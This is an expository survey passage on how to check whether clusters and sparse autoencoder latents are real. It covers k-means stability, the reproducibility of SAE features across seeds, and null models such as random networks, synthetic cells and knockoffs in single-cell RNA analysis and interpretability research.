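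Their own example places the cells on a line, half spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. There are two groups, but the analyst sets k-means to find three, so it has to cut one group in half. Cutting the left group puts the centres at 1, 3 and 14, and cutting the right group puts them at 2, 13 and 15. The average squared distance from the centre is 4²/12, or 1.33, for an uncut group and 2²/12, or 0.33, for each half of a cut one. Either cut gives an overall average of 0.83, so small random differences between samples decide which group k-means cuts. The result therefore changes between samples, which is a correct sign that three is too many.

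If the right group instead contains 51% of the cells, the cost function is 0.49 × 1.33 + 0.51 × 0.33, or 0.82, when that group is cut and 0.84 when the left group is cut. With enough cells, an algorithm that always minimizes the cost function will cut the right group every time. The three clusters are as wrong as before, but the instability that would have revealed this is gone. Since real populations are almost never perfectly balanced, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is a poor tool for finding the number of clusters. They also note that an algorithm that puts everything into one cluster, whatever the data, is perfectly stable.

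Von Luxburg later argued that the conclusion is largely an artefact of assuming an ideal algorithm. Real k-means starts from random centres and often stops at a grouping that no small adjustment can improve, even though a better one exists. In the example, a run that starts with two centres in the left group and one in the right will stay that way, with an objective value of 0.84. Different starts therefore still give different cuts, so the result is unstable. She cites a proof for two well-separated bell-shaped groups on a line. K-means is stable there with two centres and a suitable way of choosing the starting points, but with three centres it splits one group in about half of the runs and the other group in the rest.

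Her reply restores the warning against too many clusters but not the one against too few. In her example, k-means has to sort three groups into two clusters. The groups are at the top left, top right and lower left of a plot. When they are equal in size, k-means nearly always merges the top two, so the result looks stable. When the top right group contains 60% of the points, k-means sometimes merges the top two and sometimes the left two. Two is the wrong number of clusters in both cases.

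Von Luxburg's defence also depends on the algorithm sometimes failing to find the best grouping. Analysts often run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest objective value. This makes them more likely to find the best grouping, but it may also remove instability that would have helped them detect a poor clustering. She limits her conclusions to data with around 10 true clusters, not around 100, and to groups that a centre can represent. A large cell atlas exceeds the first limit, and an SAE with tens of thousands of latents is far beyond it. Instability is good evidence against a particular set of clusters, much stronger than the evidence stability provides in favour of one.

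### Matching latents from different seeds

SAEs are also sensitive to their starting points. Their training loss has many local optima, so two runs on the same activations can end with different dictionaries, which is jumping in von Luxburg's sense. Measuring the difference requires a rule for deciding when two latents are the same, because latents can be reordered without changing what the SAE does.

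*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest counterpart, even if several latents share the same one. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.6 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The simpler rule matches both A1 and A2 to B1, so both pass a threshold of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, and only A2 passes.

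Paulo and Belrose add a stricter condition. They match the SAEs once by their encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active, and once by their decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give the same pair and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similarly strict measure alongside two looser ones, the average cosine between each latent and its nearest counterpart and the share of latents for which this cosine exceeds 0.7. The paper also ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counts opposite directions as similar. Percentages of shared features are therefore hard to interpret without the matching rule.

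Latents can be matched by their activations as well as their directions. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks trained to solve physics equations, also correlates the activations of matched latents, because two latents may add nearly the same direction while responding to partly different inputs.

### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained every SAE on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%.

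With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. But nine runs cannot distinguish a latent that never returns from one that returns rarely. A latent with a 10% chance of appearing in any other run would have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of being missing from all eight.

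Some latents that appeared in only one run were still interpretable, although latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average. One latent without a counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest match in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it is not typical, but it shows that a single run can miss an interpretable latent.

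Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more to be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents, had found over 90% of latents in common. Another encouraging result, from matching latents between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2, was probably due in part to a shared seed. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the published collection had started from the same seed.

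To estimate how often individual latents return, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents returned in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable.

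### Why 42% and 0.75 are not rival estimates

The average reappearance rate over all latents equals the share of latents that have a match in a typical other run. So 0.75 appears to be a second, higher measurement of the same quantity as 42%, although the two studies differ in nearly everything else.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 42% of latents shared | Average reappearance of about 0.75 |
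| Model | Pythia 160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of one feedforward block | Running sum of all blocks up to layer 7 |
| Latents per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training | 8 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens |
| Directions that must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Counterparts | One for each latent | Several latents may share one |

Requiring the encoder directions to match as well can only lower the count. The larger dictionary probably lowered it too, given the effect of size that Paulo and Belrose found, but their longer training should have raised it. The rule about sharing counterparts matters least, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same percentage with nearest counterparts, and Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches with the Hungarian algorithm. Measuring how much each of the other differences contributes to the gap would require changing them one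 at a time.

Gerasimov and colleagues did make such a comparison between SAE designs, on one layer of GPT-2 and with the same dictionary size.

| SAE design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
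| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. In the first four rows, which have about the same number of active latents, the designs with more stable latents explain less of the variance, but the trade-off is not strict. A JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents and a TopK SAE with 80 both explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK SAE's.

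A version of the objection by Ben-David and colleagues applies here. The TopK SAEs with fewer active latents were more stable, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that too few active latents force an SAE to mix features that tend to occur together. If they are right, a researcher who chose the sparsity by stability alone could get latents that mix features in the same way on every run.

### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

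Gerasimov and colleagues tested what the unstable latents contribute by removing latents from the reconstruction. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team removed four times as many unstable latents to make the test fairer. Removing stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions.

The two groups also respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable latents often mention spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", and 38.9% of them contain the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents. The word "phrase" appears in 32.0% of descriptions for stable latents and 4.1% for unstable ones. Given only the descriptions, the language model GPT-5 sorted latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

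A latent that does not reappear in another run may still belong to a subspace that does. In the earlier example of the circle, two sets of latents spanned the same plane although no latent in one set matched any in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing the spaces that the unstable latents span in different runs. The main axes of that space in one SAE also accurately described the unstable latents of other SAEs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did about as well on another.

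They then built an artificial case with a known answer. It had 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did learn the region that contained them. When too many directions share too small a space, different training runs can produce different combinations of them.

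This shows that crowding can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2. By one measure, the unstable latents there effectively use 59% to 65% of the layer's dimensions, far more than the two of a plane, and the stable latents use about 80%. A subspace that large would capture much of any set of directions by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues present crowding as one mechanism, and some latents may be unstable for other reasons.

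If two SAE runs divide the same subspace differently, a researcher can compare or modify the whole subspace and get similar results from both. The label for a single latent within it is much less reliable.

### Reconstruction converges before the dictionary does

Some disagreement between seeds comes from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ICML 2026), Liu tracked SAEs during training on a small network that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (20 passes through the data), but agreement between seeds continued to rise for more than 1,000 epochs.

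Liu measures agreement by the average cosine between each latent and its nearest counterpart in another SAE. This average is above zero even for random dictionaries, because one of many random directions will always lie fairly close. In 128 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√128, or 0.09, but the highest of a thousand such cosines is usually a little under 0.3. Agreement in the arithmetic network eventually reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. In Pythia 410M, SAEs of several sizes all reached between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random value after enough training. Raw cosines from different studies are hard to compare because the random value depends on the number of dimensions and latents.

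*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, also from ICML 2026, reports an extreme case in which SAEs with limited training seemed to have converged, judging by reconstruction error, while their agreement was within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training brought the decoder directions closer together, but agreement in the latents' activation patterns and effects lagged behind. A study that matches only decoder directions, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, may therefore overstate how similar two SAEs are.

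Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the SAEs have learned about the network. When Liu reset latents that had stopped responding, the average cosine jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below its level in runs without resets. A researcher who stopped at epoch 10 would have reported excellent stability that came only from the resets.

More training does not remove all the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main design on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

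### Pooling latents from several runs

If each run finds only some of the latents, one can collect them from many runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, dropping any whose direction had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with a latent already in the pool. They estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared, built a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent ones, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

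The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its descriptions scored slightly higher (0.850 versus 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of whether removing latents changes a chosen concept. An SAE built from the least frequent latents performed worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time.

This is close to consensus clustering and has the same drawback. A dictionary of the most frequent latents would probably leave out the latent for Supreme Court citations, which had no counterpart in the second SAE. But this loss is easier to avoid than in clustering, where researchers have to choose between two ways of dividing the same cells. A researcher with enough computing power could keep the rare latents in a larger dictionary, though there would be more latents to interpret and more overlap among them.

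The brief training also changed some of the pooled latents. Before it, every selected latent had a reasonable chance of reappearing in other runs, at least about 30% in one experiment. Afterwards, some had moved to directions that seldom reappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the less stable directions help with reconstruction, so a dictionary that excluded them completely would probably describe the activations less well.

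## Null models and clusters found in uniform data

A program that always splits a uniform population in the same place will pass a stability test. Researchers can expose this error by running the same analysis on a null model, which is data or a system that lacks the structure they are looking for. Any categories found there must come from the method or from noise.

### One brain sample sequenced 48 times

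Severson, Owen and colleagues (2018) made a null model in the laboratory for *BEARscc determines robustness of single-cell clusters using simulated technical replicates*. They prepared RNA from human brain tissue as a single library, diluted it to the concentration found in one cell, and sequenced 48 portions of it. They also sequenced 45 blanks, which held only control RNA and traces of contamination. A correct clustering would have two groups, brain and blank. All three clustering programs they tried (RaceID2, BackSPIN and SC3) returned false clusters, some of which just separated the two batches in which the laboratory had processed the samples.

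The control RNA consisted of spike-ins, foreign molecules that a laboratory adds to every sample in the same known amounts, so variation in their counts reflects measurement noise. BEARscc uses the spike-in counts to estimate how much a gene's count would change if the same cell were measured again, and how often it would fall to zero by chance. It then simulates many repeat measurements, clusters each one, and records co-clustering frequencies, as chooseR does.

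Each cluster's score is how often its cells join each other in these records, on average, minus how often they join outsiders. A cluster whose cells join each other in 90% of the simulated repeats and outsiders in 20% has a score of 0.7. If those frequencies are 60% and 65%, the score is −0.05, and the cluster is probably an artefact of noise. BEARscc regroups the cells by how often they join each other and uses the number of clusters that gives the highest score.

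On the laboratory control, this correction separated brain from blank samples and removed the batch clusters, although with RaceID2 three samples with very few molecules remained as false clusters. On 3,005 mouse brain cells, it reduced BackSPIN's 24 clusters to 11 and raised the ARI with the manually curated cell types from 0.55 to 0.72. The correction can also leave too few clusters. Severson and colleagues expected three clusters in worm embryos from three stages of development, but the correction reduced RaceID2's 10 clusters to 2, while it reduced BackSPIN's 34 to 7.

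BEARscc also cast doubt on a published distinction between stem-like cells in the mouse intestine and their dividing descendants. These two clusters, the largest in the data, scored only 0.20 and −0.07. Severson and colleagues think that the cells lie on a gradient between two states and that measurement noise produced the sharp boundary.

This null model covers only measurement noise. Cells of a single type also differ biologically, and a repeat measurement would reproduce those differences. A program that splits one type along such a difference could therefore score well, except on cells near the boundary.

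### Double dipping

The usual test for marker genes assumes that the clusters were defined without using the gene counts, but the clustering program used the same counts. Statisticians call this reuse of the data double dipping.

Suppose that 200 cells belong to one type and that the activity of some gene follows a bell curve across them. If a program splits the cells at the average, the mean of the upper half is about 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, and the mean of the lower half is the same distance below. An ordinary t-test on the two halves gives t ≈ 19, far beyond any conventional threshold, although there is only one population. A second gene with a correlation of just 0.3 with the first will also differ between the halves, by about 0.5 standard deviations, which gives t ≈ 3.5 and a p-value below 0.001. Collecting more cells makes the problem worse, because with 2,000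 cells the second gene reaches t ≈ 11.

Correcting for the number of genes tested doesn't help. Such corrections aim to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among all findings, but they need a correct p-value for each gene. Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ClusterDE*, simulated 200 datasets, each with a single type of T cell, and set a target FDR of 5%. Every marker found in a uniform population is false, so the actual FDR is the share of datasets in which a method reports any marker. The standard Seurat analysis had an actual FDR of 100% with all five statistical tests they tried.

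They then analyzed five real datasets, each from a pure cell line that should count as a single type. Seurat reported thousands of marker genes between its two clusters, in many cases more than half of all genes. So did two methods that other researchers had proposed as corrections for double dipping. Some of these genes may vary for real biological reasons, such as how far each cell has got through division, but they still don't mark two cell types.

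Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic control removes spurious discoveries from double dipping* that double dipping does little harm when the cell types are far apart and the clusters match them. The risk is greatest for the ambiguous clusters that analysts most want to check.

### Holding out cells or molecules

Holding out some of the data, the usual solution in machine learning, doesn't prevent double dipping here. An analyst could cluster half of the cells and test for markers in the other half, but the second half also needs cluster labels, and the analyst can only assign them by looking at the same gene counts that will be tested.

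The truncated normal test, one of the two failed corrections, is meant to allow for this. It clusters the first half of the cells, trains a classifier to separate the two clusters, and uses the classifier to label the second half. It then checks whether a gene's values in the two labelled groups look like two pieces of a single bell curve cut by the classifier. The test works only if log-transformed gene activity follows a bell curve, which poorly describes a gene measured at zero in most cells.

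The other, count splitting, holds out molecules instead. It randomly assigns each counted molecule to a training table or a test table, so a count of 10 for one gene in one cell might become 6 and 4. The analyst finds clusters in the training table and tests for markers in the test table. Because both tables contain the same cells, the cluster labels carry over.

If a gene's count follows a Poisson distribution with the same mean λ in every cell, its two halves are independent, so a cluster that arose by chance in one table has no effect on the other. If λ varies between cells with variance V, an even split leaves the halves with a covariance of V/4, and cells with a high count in the training table tend to have a high count in the test table too. When many genes vary together, a clustering program can split the cells along this shared variation, and the same genes will then differ between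 the clusters in the test table.

This probably explains much of what Song and colleagues found. In their simulated T cells, both corrections gave nearly correct p-values for largely uncorrelated genes, but far too many small p-values for correlated genes. They attribute the failure to the fact that both methods were originally validated on simulations with independent genes.

Whether count splitting is wrong here depends on the question. It correctly detects that the two groups differ in average gene activity, but it can't distinguish two cell types from the two ends of one variable population. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* addresses double dipping by correcting the p-value itself for the fact that the clustering algorithm chose the groups.

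### Synthetic cells as a control

ClusterDE takes two clusters that an analyst is unsure about and compares the real cells with synthetic ones that form a single population. The method has four steps.

In the first, it fits a model of one cell type to all the cells in both clusters. The model assumes that each gene's counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which is like a Poisson distribution with extra variation. To capture correlations, the program converts each count to its rank within the gene's own distribution, then to the matching value on a bell curve, and calculates how these values correlate between genes. To make synthetic cells, it draws correlated values from bell curves and converts them back to counts. The synthetic cells have nearly the same averages, variances and correlations as the real ones, but no gap between the two clusters.

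In the second step, the analyst's usual program splits both the real and the synthetic cells into two clusters. In the third, the usual test compares each gene between the clusters in each dataset. The gene's score S is −log₁₀ of its p-value, so a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁰ gives a score of 40. In the last step, ClusterDE subtracts the score in the synthetic data from the score in the real data:

C = S_real − S_synthetic

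If a gene has p-values of 10⁻⁴⁰ in the real data and 10⁻³⁸ in the synthetic data, its contrast score C is only 2, because splitting a uniform population would have produced nearly the same difference. A gene with p-values of 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻³ has a contrast score of 37.

To choose a cutoff, ClusterDE assumes that genes which are not markers have contrast scores spread evenly around zero. The number of scores below −t then estimates how many non-markers lie above t. For a target FDR of q, the cutoff is the smallest t for which

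(1 + number of genes with C ≤ −t) / (number of genes with C ≥ t) ≤ q

If 100 genes lie above 5 and 4 lie below −5, the ratio is (4 + 1)/100, and the program accepts all 100 genes at a target of 5%. Because of the added 1, the ratio can't fall to 5% unless at least 20 genes pass, even with no negative scores. ClusterDE therefore can't report a difference between two types that differ in just ten genes, so an empty list is weak evidence that two clusters are the same.

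On the five cell lines, ClusterDE found no markers in 22 of the 25 combinations of dataset and statistical test, including every combination that used its default test. In the simulated T cells, it kept the FDR below 5% for three of the five tests. For the other two, the FDR reached 28% and 16%, compared with 68% and 100% for count splitting. Unlike the cell lines, the simulation somewhat favours ClusterDE, because Song and colleagues generated the test data with the same program that ClusterDE uses to generate its synthetic cells.

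A method could avoid false markers by never reporting any genes, so Song and colleagues also tested ClusterDE on two known kinds of monocyte. In four datasets where the clusters matched these subtypes reasonably well, ClusterDE reported between 55 and 173 genes, while the truncated normal test always reported at least 1,187. ClusterDE ranked *FCGR3A*, a standard marker of the difference, among its top ten or so, and usually ranked *B2M*, a gene active in most cells, below 1,000th. Seurat ranked both between about 10th and 100th. The comparison left out four other datasets where the clusters matched the subtypes poorly, a problem that no test of marker genes can correct.

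### Artificial genes and shuffled labels

ClusterDE checks marker genes, but the analyst must still decide whether to merge the clusters. In *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing*, DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues automate that decision. For every real gene, they add an artificial one with a similar distribution of counts but no connection to any cell type. They then preprocess and cluster the whole table, so the artificial genes have the same chance as the real ones to look like markers. If no real genes stand out from the artificial ones between two clusters, the program treats this as over-clustering and starts again with fewer clusters.

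In a simulation with one cell type, Seurat's default clustering found four clusters and this method found one. It had the highest adjusted Rand index (ARI) in 17 of 20 mouse tissues with manually curated cell types. In limb muscle, which has six curated types, it found six clusters with an ARI of 0.97.

CHOIR (2025), one of the methods it outperformed, found 16 clusters in the limb muscle, with an ARI of 0.40. CHOIR builds a tree of clusters and decides which branches to merge. For two neighbouring clusters, it trains a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell their cells apart. It then runs a permutation test, repeating the training with the cluster labels shuffled among the cells. If the real labels are no easier to predict than the shuffled ones, it merges the clusters.

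Shuffled labels are a weak null model for testing whether a cluster boundary is real, because they are unrelated to the gene counts, while cluster labels are computed from those counts. If an algorithm cuts a smooth line of cells at an arbitrary point, a classifier can learn where the cut is and sort new cells almost perfectly, which it could never do with shuffled labels. An arbitrary boundary can therefore pass the permutation test. However, some of CHOIR's 16 clusters may be genuine subtypes that the curators did not separate, and the ARI would still penalize them.

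A third method in the comparison, sc-SHC, made the opposite error and returned a single cluster for several tissues, including the pancreas.

| Method | What it compares the data with | What it assumes in the absence of separate types |
|---|---|---|
| BEARscc | Simulated repeat measurements | Clusters change when only measurement noise changes |
| Truncated normal test | Held-out cells | Each gene follows one bell curve, cut at the cluster boundary |
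| Count splitting | Held-out molecules | The two halves of each count are independent |
| ClusterDE | Synthetic cells | Genes correlate, but each has a single peak |
| Artificial genes | Synthetic genes | Real genes differ between clusters no more than artificial ones |
| CHOIR | Shuffled cluster labels | Gene counts do not predict the labels |

### A significant split may not be a cell type

Rejecting any of these null models shows only that the data do not fit that particular description of uniform cells. Batch effects, cell division and responses to infection can each produce two clearly separate groups. DenAdel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may split one cell type into several if its cells come from different batches. A population with no groups might also fail to fit a negative binomial model if its counts have an unusual distribution.

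ClusterDE can also miss real differences between cells. Its synthetic cells reproduce the correlations in the real data, including those along a gradient. If immature cells turn gradually into mature ones, the synthetic data will contain a similar gradient, and few genes will stand out against it, even though the cells at the two ends are different. Song and colleagues accept this deliberately, arguing that when every gene has a single peak across two clusters, one cannot tell from the counts alone whether the clusters are separate types or arbitrary divisions of a continuum. Like Zeng, they note that a continuum can be divided endlessly.

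This in effect adopts a definition of cell type close to Zeng and Sanes's proposal to draw boundaries only at gaps. A biologist who defines types by function or lineage could accept a split that ClusterDE rejects, but would need evidence beyond the gene counts.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

For an SAE, the nearest equivalent to a pure cell line is a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of each. One version used the weights from before training. Another replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and a third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters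 and leaves the network. As a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in other passages. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control were near chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored higher, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separate trained from random single-layer networks.

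The descriptions of the random networks' latents are not wrong, though. A pure cell line contains no cell types to find, but a random network still receives real text, in which words recur and most words are absent from any one passage. Heap and colleagues show why random weights needn't destroy this pattern. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set,

x = Dz

where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list with few non-zero entries. After multiplication by a random matrix W, the result is

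Wx = (WD)z

z is unchanged even though the directions have changed, so the same few items are active as before. An SAE can recover these items, which can then get accurate descriptions such as "the word 'short'". In toy experiments, random networks with non-linear steps also seemed to make their inputs even sparser. Heap and colleagues do not determine how much each effect contributes.

The latents from trained and random networks did differ in a way that the description scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks it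 stayed low, so their latents mostly detected one or a few particular tokens. The team claims only that a high average score is poor evidence that SAEs learn something extra from trained networks, not that they learn nothing extra.

### Freezing the autoencoder instead

Another null model leaves the network unchanged but limits what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested three versions on Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 73,728 latents. They fixed the decoder at random directions in the first version and fixed the encoder instead in the second. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction had to stay at least 0.8.

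A fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the version with a frozen decoder 58%, and the version with a frozen encoder 60%. Another fully trained design had a description score of 0.90, and its soft-frozen version scored 0.88. The team also looked for the single latent that best predicted a concept, such as whether a review was positive. In one setting, the SAE with a frozen decoder and the fully trained one both reached 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With so many latents, some will predict a concept by chance. The soft-frozen SAEs also did as well as the fully trained ones on a test that edits the model's answers by changing latents.

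The soft-frozen SAE's decoder could still have learned a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that was originally at right angles to it. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given target. The fully frozen versions, which generally did worse, are therefore the fairer test of whether learning matters.

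Korznikov and colleagues also ran a positive control, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of them came close to only three. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other designs found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Explained variance was about the same for all four designs, so it could not have been used to pick the best one.

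### Testing a finding against random networks

Comparing averages doesn't show how large a difference between a trained and a random network must be to count. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* sets out a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested.

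The test starts with any measure T of how well an explanation fits. The researcher calculates T for the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B randomized networks, and computes

p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained one.

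The paper applies the test to probes, simple models trained to read some property from a network's activations. At every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. Much of the information these probes read is already in the tokens and survives a pass through random layers, so doing better than guessing is not enough to show what the network has computed.

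A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia 160M's representations of their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The difference was highly significant in the final layers. The trained layers therefore seem to add some geographical structure, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

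### Knockoffs for latents

These tests apply to a whole network or a whole SAE. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tries to identify which individual latents are real, using a statistical method related to DenAdel and colleagues' use of artificial genes.

He used an SAE with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-70M and ran it on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activity. For each, he generated a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original but adds no information about sentiment beyond what the original latents provide. Swapping any latent with its knockoff should leave the joint distribution of latents and knockoffs unchanged.

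Next, he trained a model to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables at once, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero. Each latent's statistic is the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

W = |β| − |β_knockoff|

A latent that helps to predict sentiment should get a larger weight than its knockoff, while a latent that doesn't help is equally likely to get a larger or smaller one. The cutoff is calculated with the same formula that ClusterDE uses. At a target FDR of 10%, the cutoff was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed. If the assumptions hold, on average at most about 13 of these should be false discoveries.

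Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as though the latents were normally distributed, which is doubtful because a typical latent is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. The FDR guarantee depends on using the right distribution, so the 10% is approximate at best. He also drew the knockoffs with a single seed, and another seed might lead to a somewhat different selection. The prediction model's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the same sentences it was trained on.

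The paper also reports that the statistics of the selected latents were 5.4 times as large as those of the rejected ones, and presents this as a sign of real signal. This is a form of double dipping, because W was used to select the latents. Selecting the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

The title overstates what the method can show. The test only measures whether a latent helps to predict sentiment, so it can't establish that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious correlations, which is how Enkhbayar describes them. A latent that responds reliably to the names of film directors could fail because those names are poor predictors of whether a review is positive. A latent that tracks sentiment could also fail if other latents carry the same information. A latent that passes might reflect a correlation in the reviews that Pythia never uses, as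 Enkhbayar partly concedes when he notes that association does not establish a causal role.

Experience in genomics also suggests caution about the number 129. When Song and colleagues applied standard knockoffs to 50 simulated datasets with 200 true marker genes each, the method selected no genes. Their setting was harder, with 9,239 genes and only 998 cells, whereas Enkhbayar had eight sentences for every latent. Marker genes also tend to be redundant, and a knockoff test measures only what a gene adds to the information from all the others. The number of discoveries may therefore depend as much on the number of variables and their overlap as on how many are real.

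The study does avoid one problem with marker genes, which is that the same data define both the groups and the variables under test. Here, people labelled the reviews without seeing the latents.

### Choosing a fair randomization

A fair null model removes the structure being tested and keeps everything else that could affect the result. Song and colleagues tried replacing ClusterDE's synthetic data with data made by shuffling each gene's values separately across the cells. This keeps each gene's average and variance but destroys the correlations between genes, and it controlled false discoveries less well than the synthetic data did. The shuffled data contain so little structure for a clustering program to detect that almost any real dataset will look structured by comparison.

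For networks, the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Null model | What stays the same | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise for each token | Trained weights | Latents follow the text at all |
| All weights random | Text and architecture | Latents reflect something the network learned |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Text, architecture and embeddings | The layers add something to the embeddings |
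| Partly trained network | Text, architecture and early learning | Latents reflect later training |
| Frozen encoder or decoder | The trained network | SAE training finds better directions than chance |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its latents | Latents predict the label |

The noise control in the first row is the easiest to beat, much like the shuffled genes. Replacing all the weights is stricter, but the result depends on how the new weights are chosen. Heap and colleagues found that networks with random weights on the same scale as the trained ones resembled the trained network more closely than the network with its own starting weights did. They suspect that this is because training changes the size of the weights. If so, researchers who compare a trained network only with its starting weights could mistake a difference in scale for learned features.

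*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating a network's activations as a null model. This is sensible for testing claims about single neurons, because a rotation mixes the neurons together. It is useless for an ordinary SAE, because rotating the encoder and decoder in the same way gives exactly the same reconstruction and sparsity.

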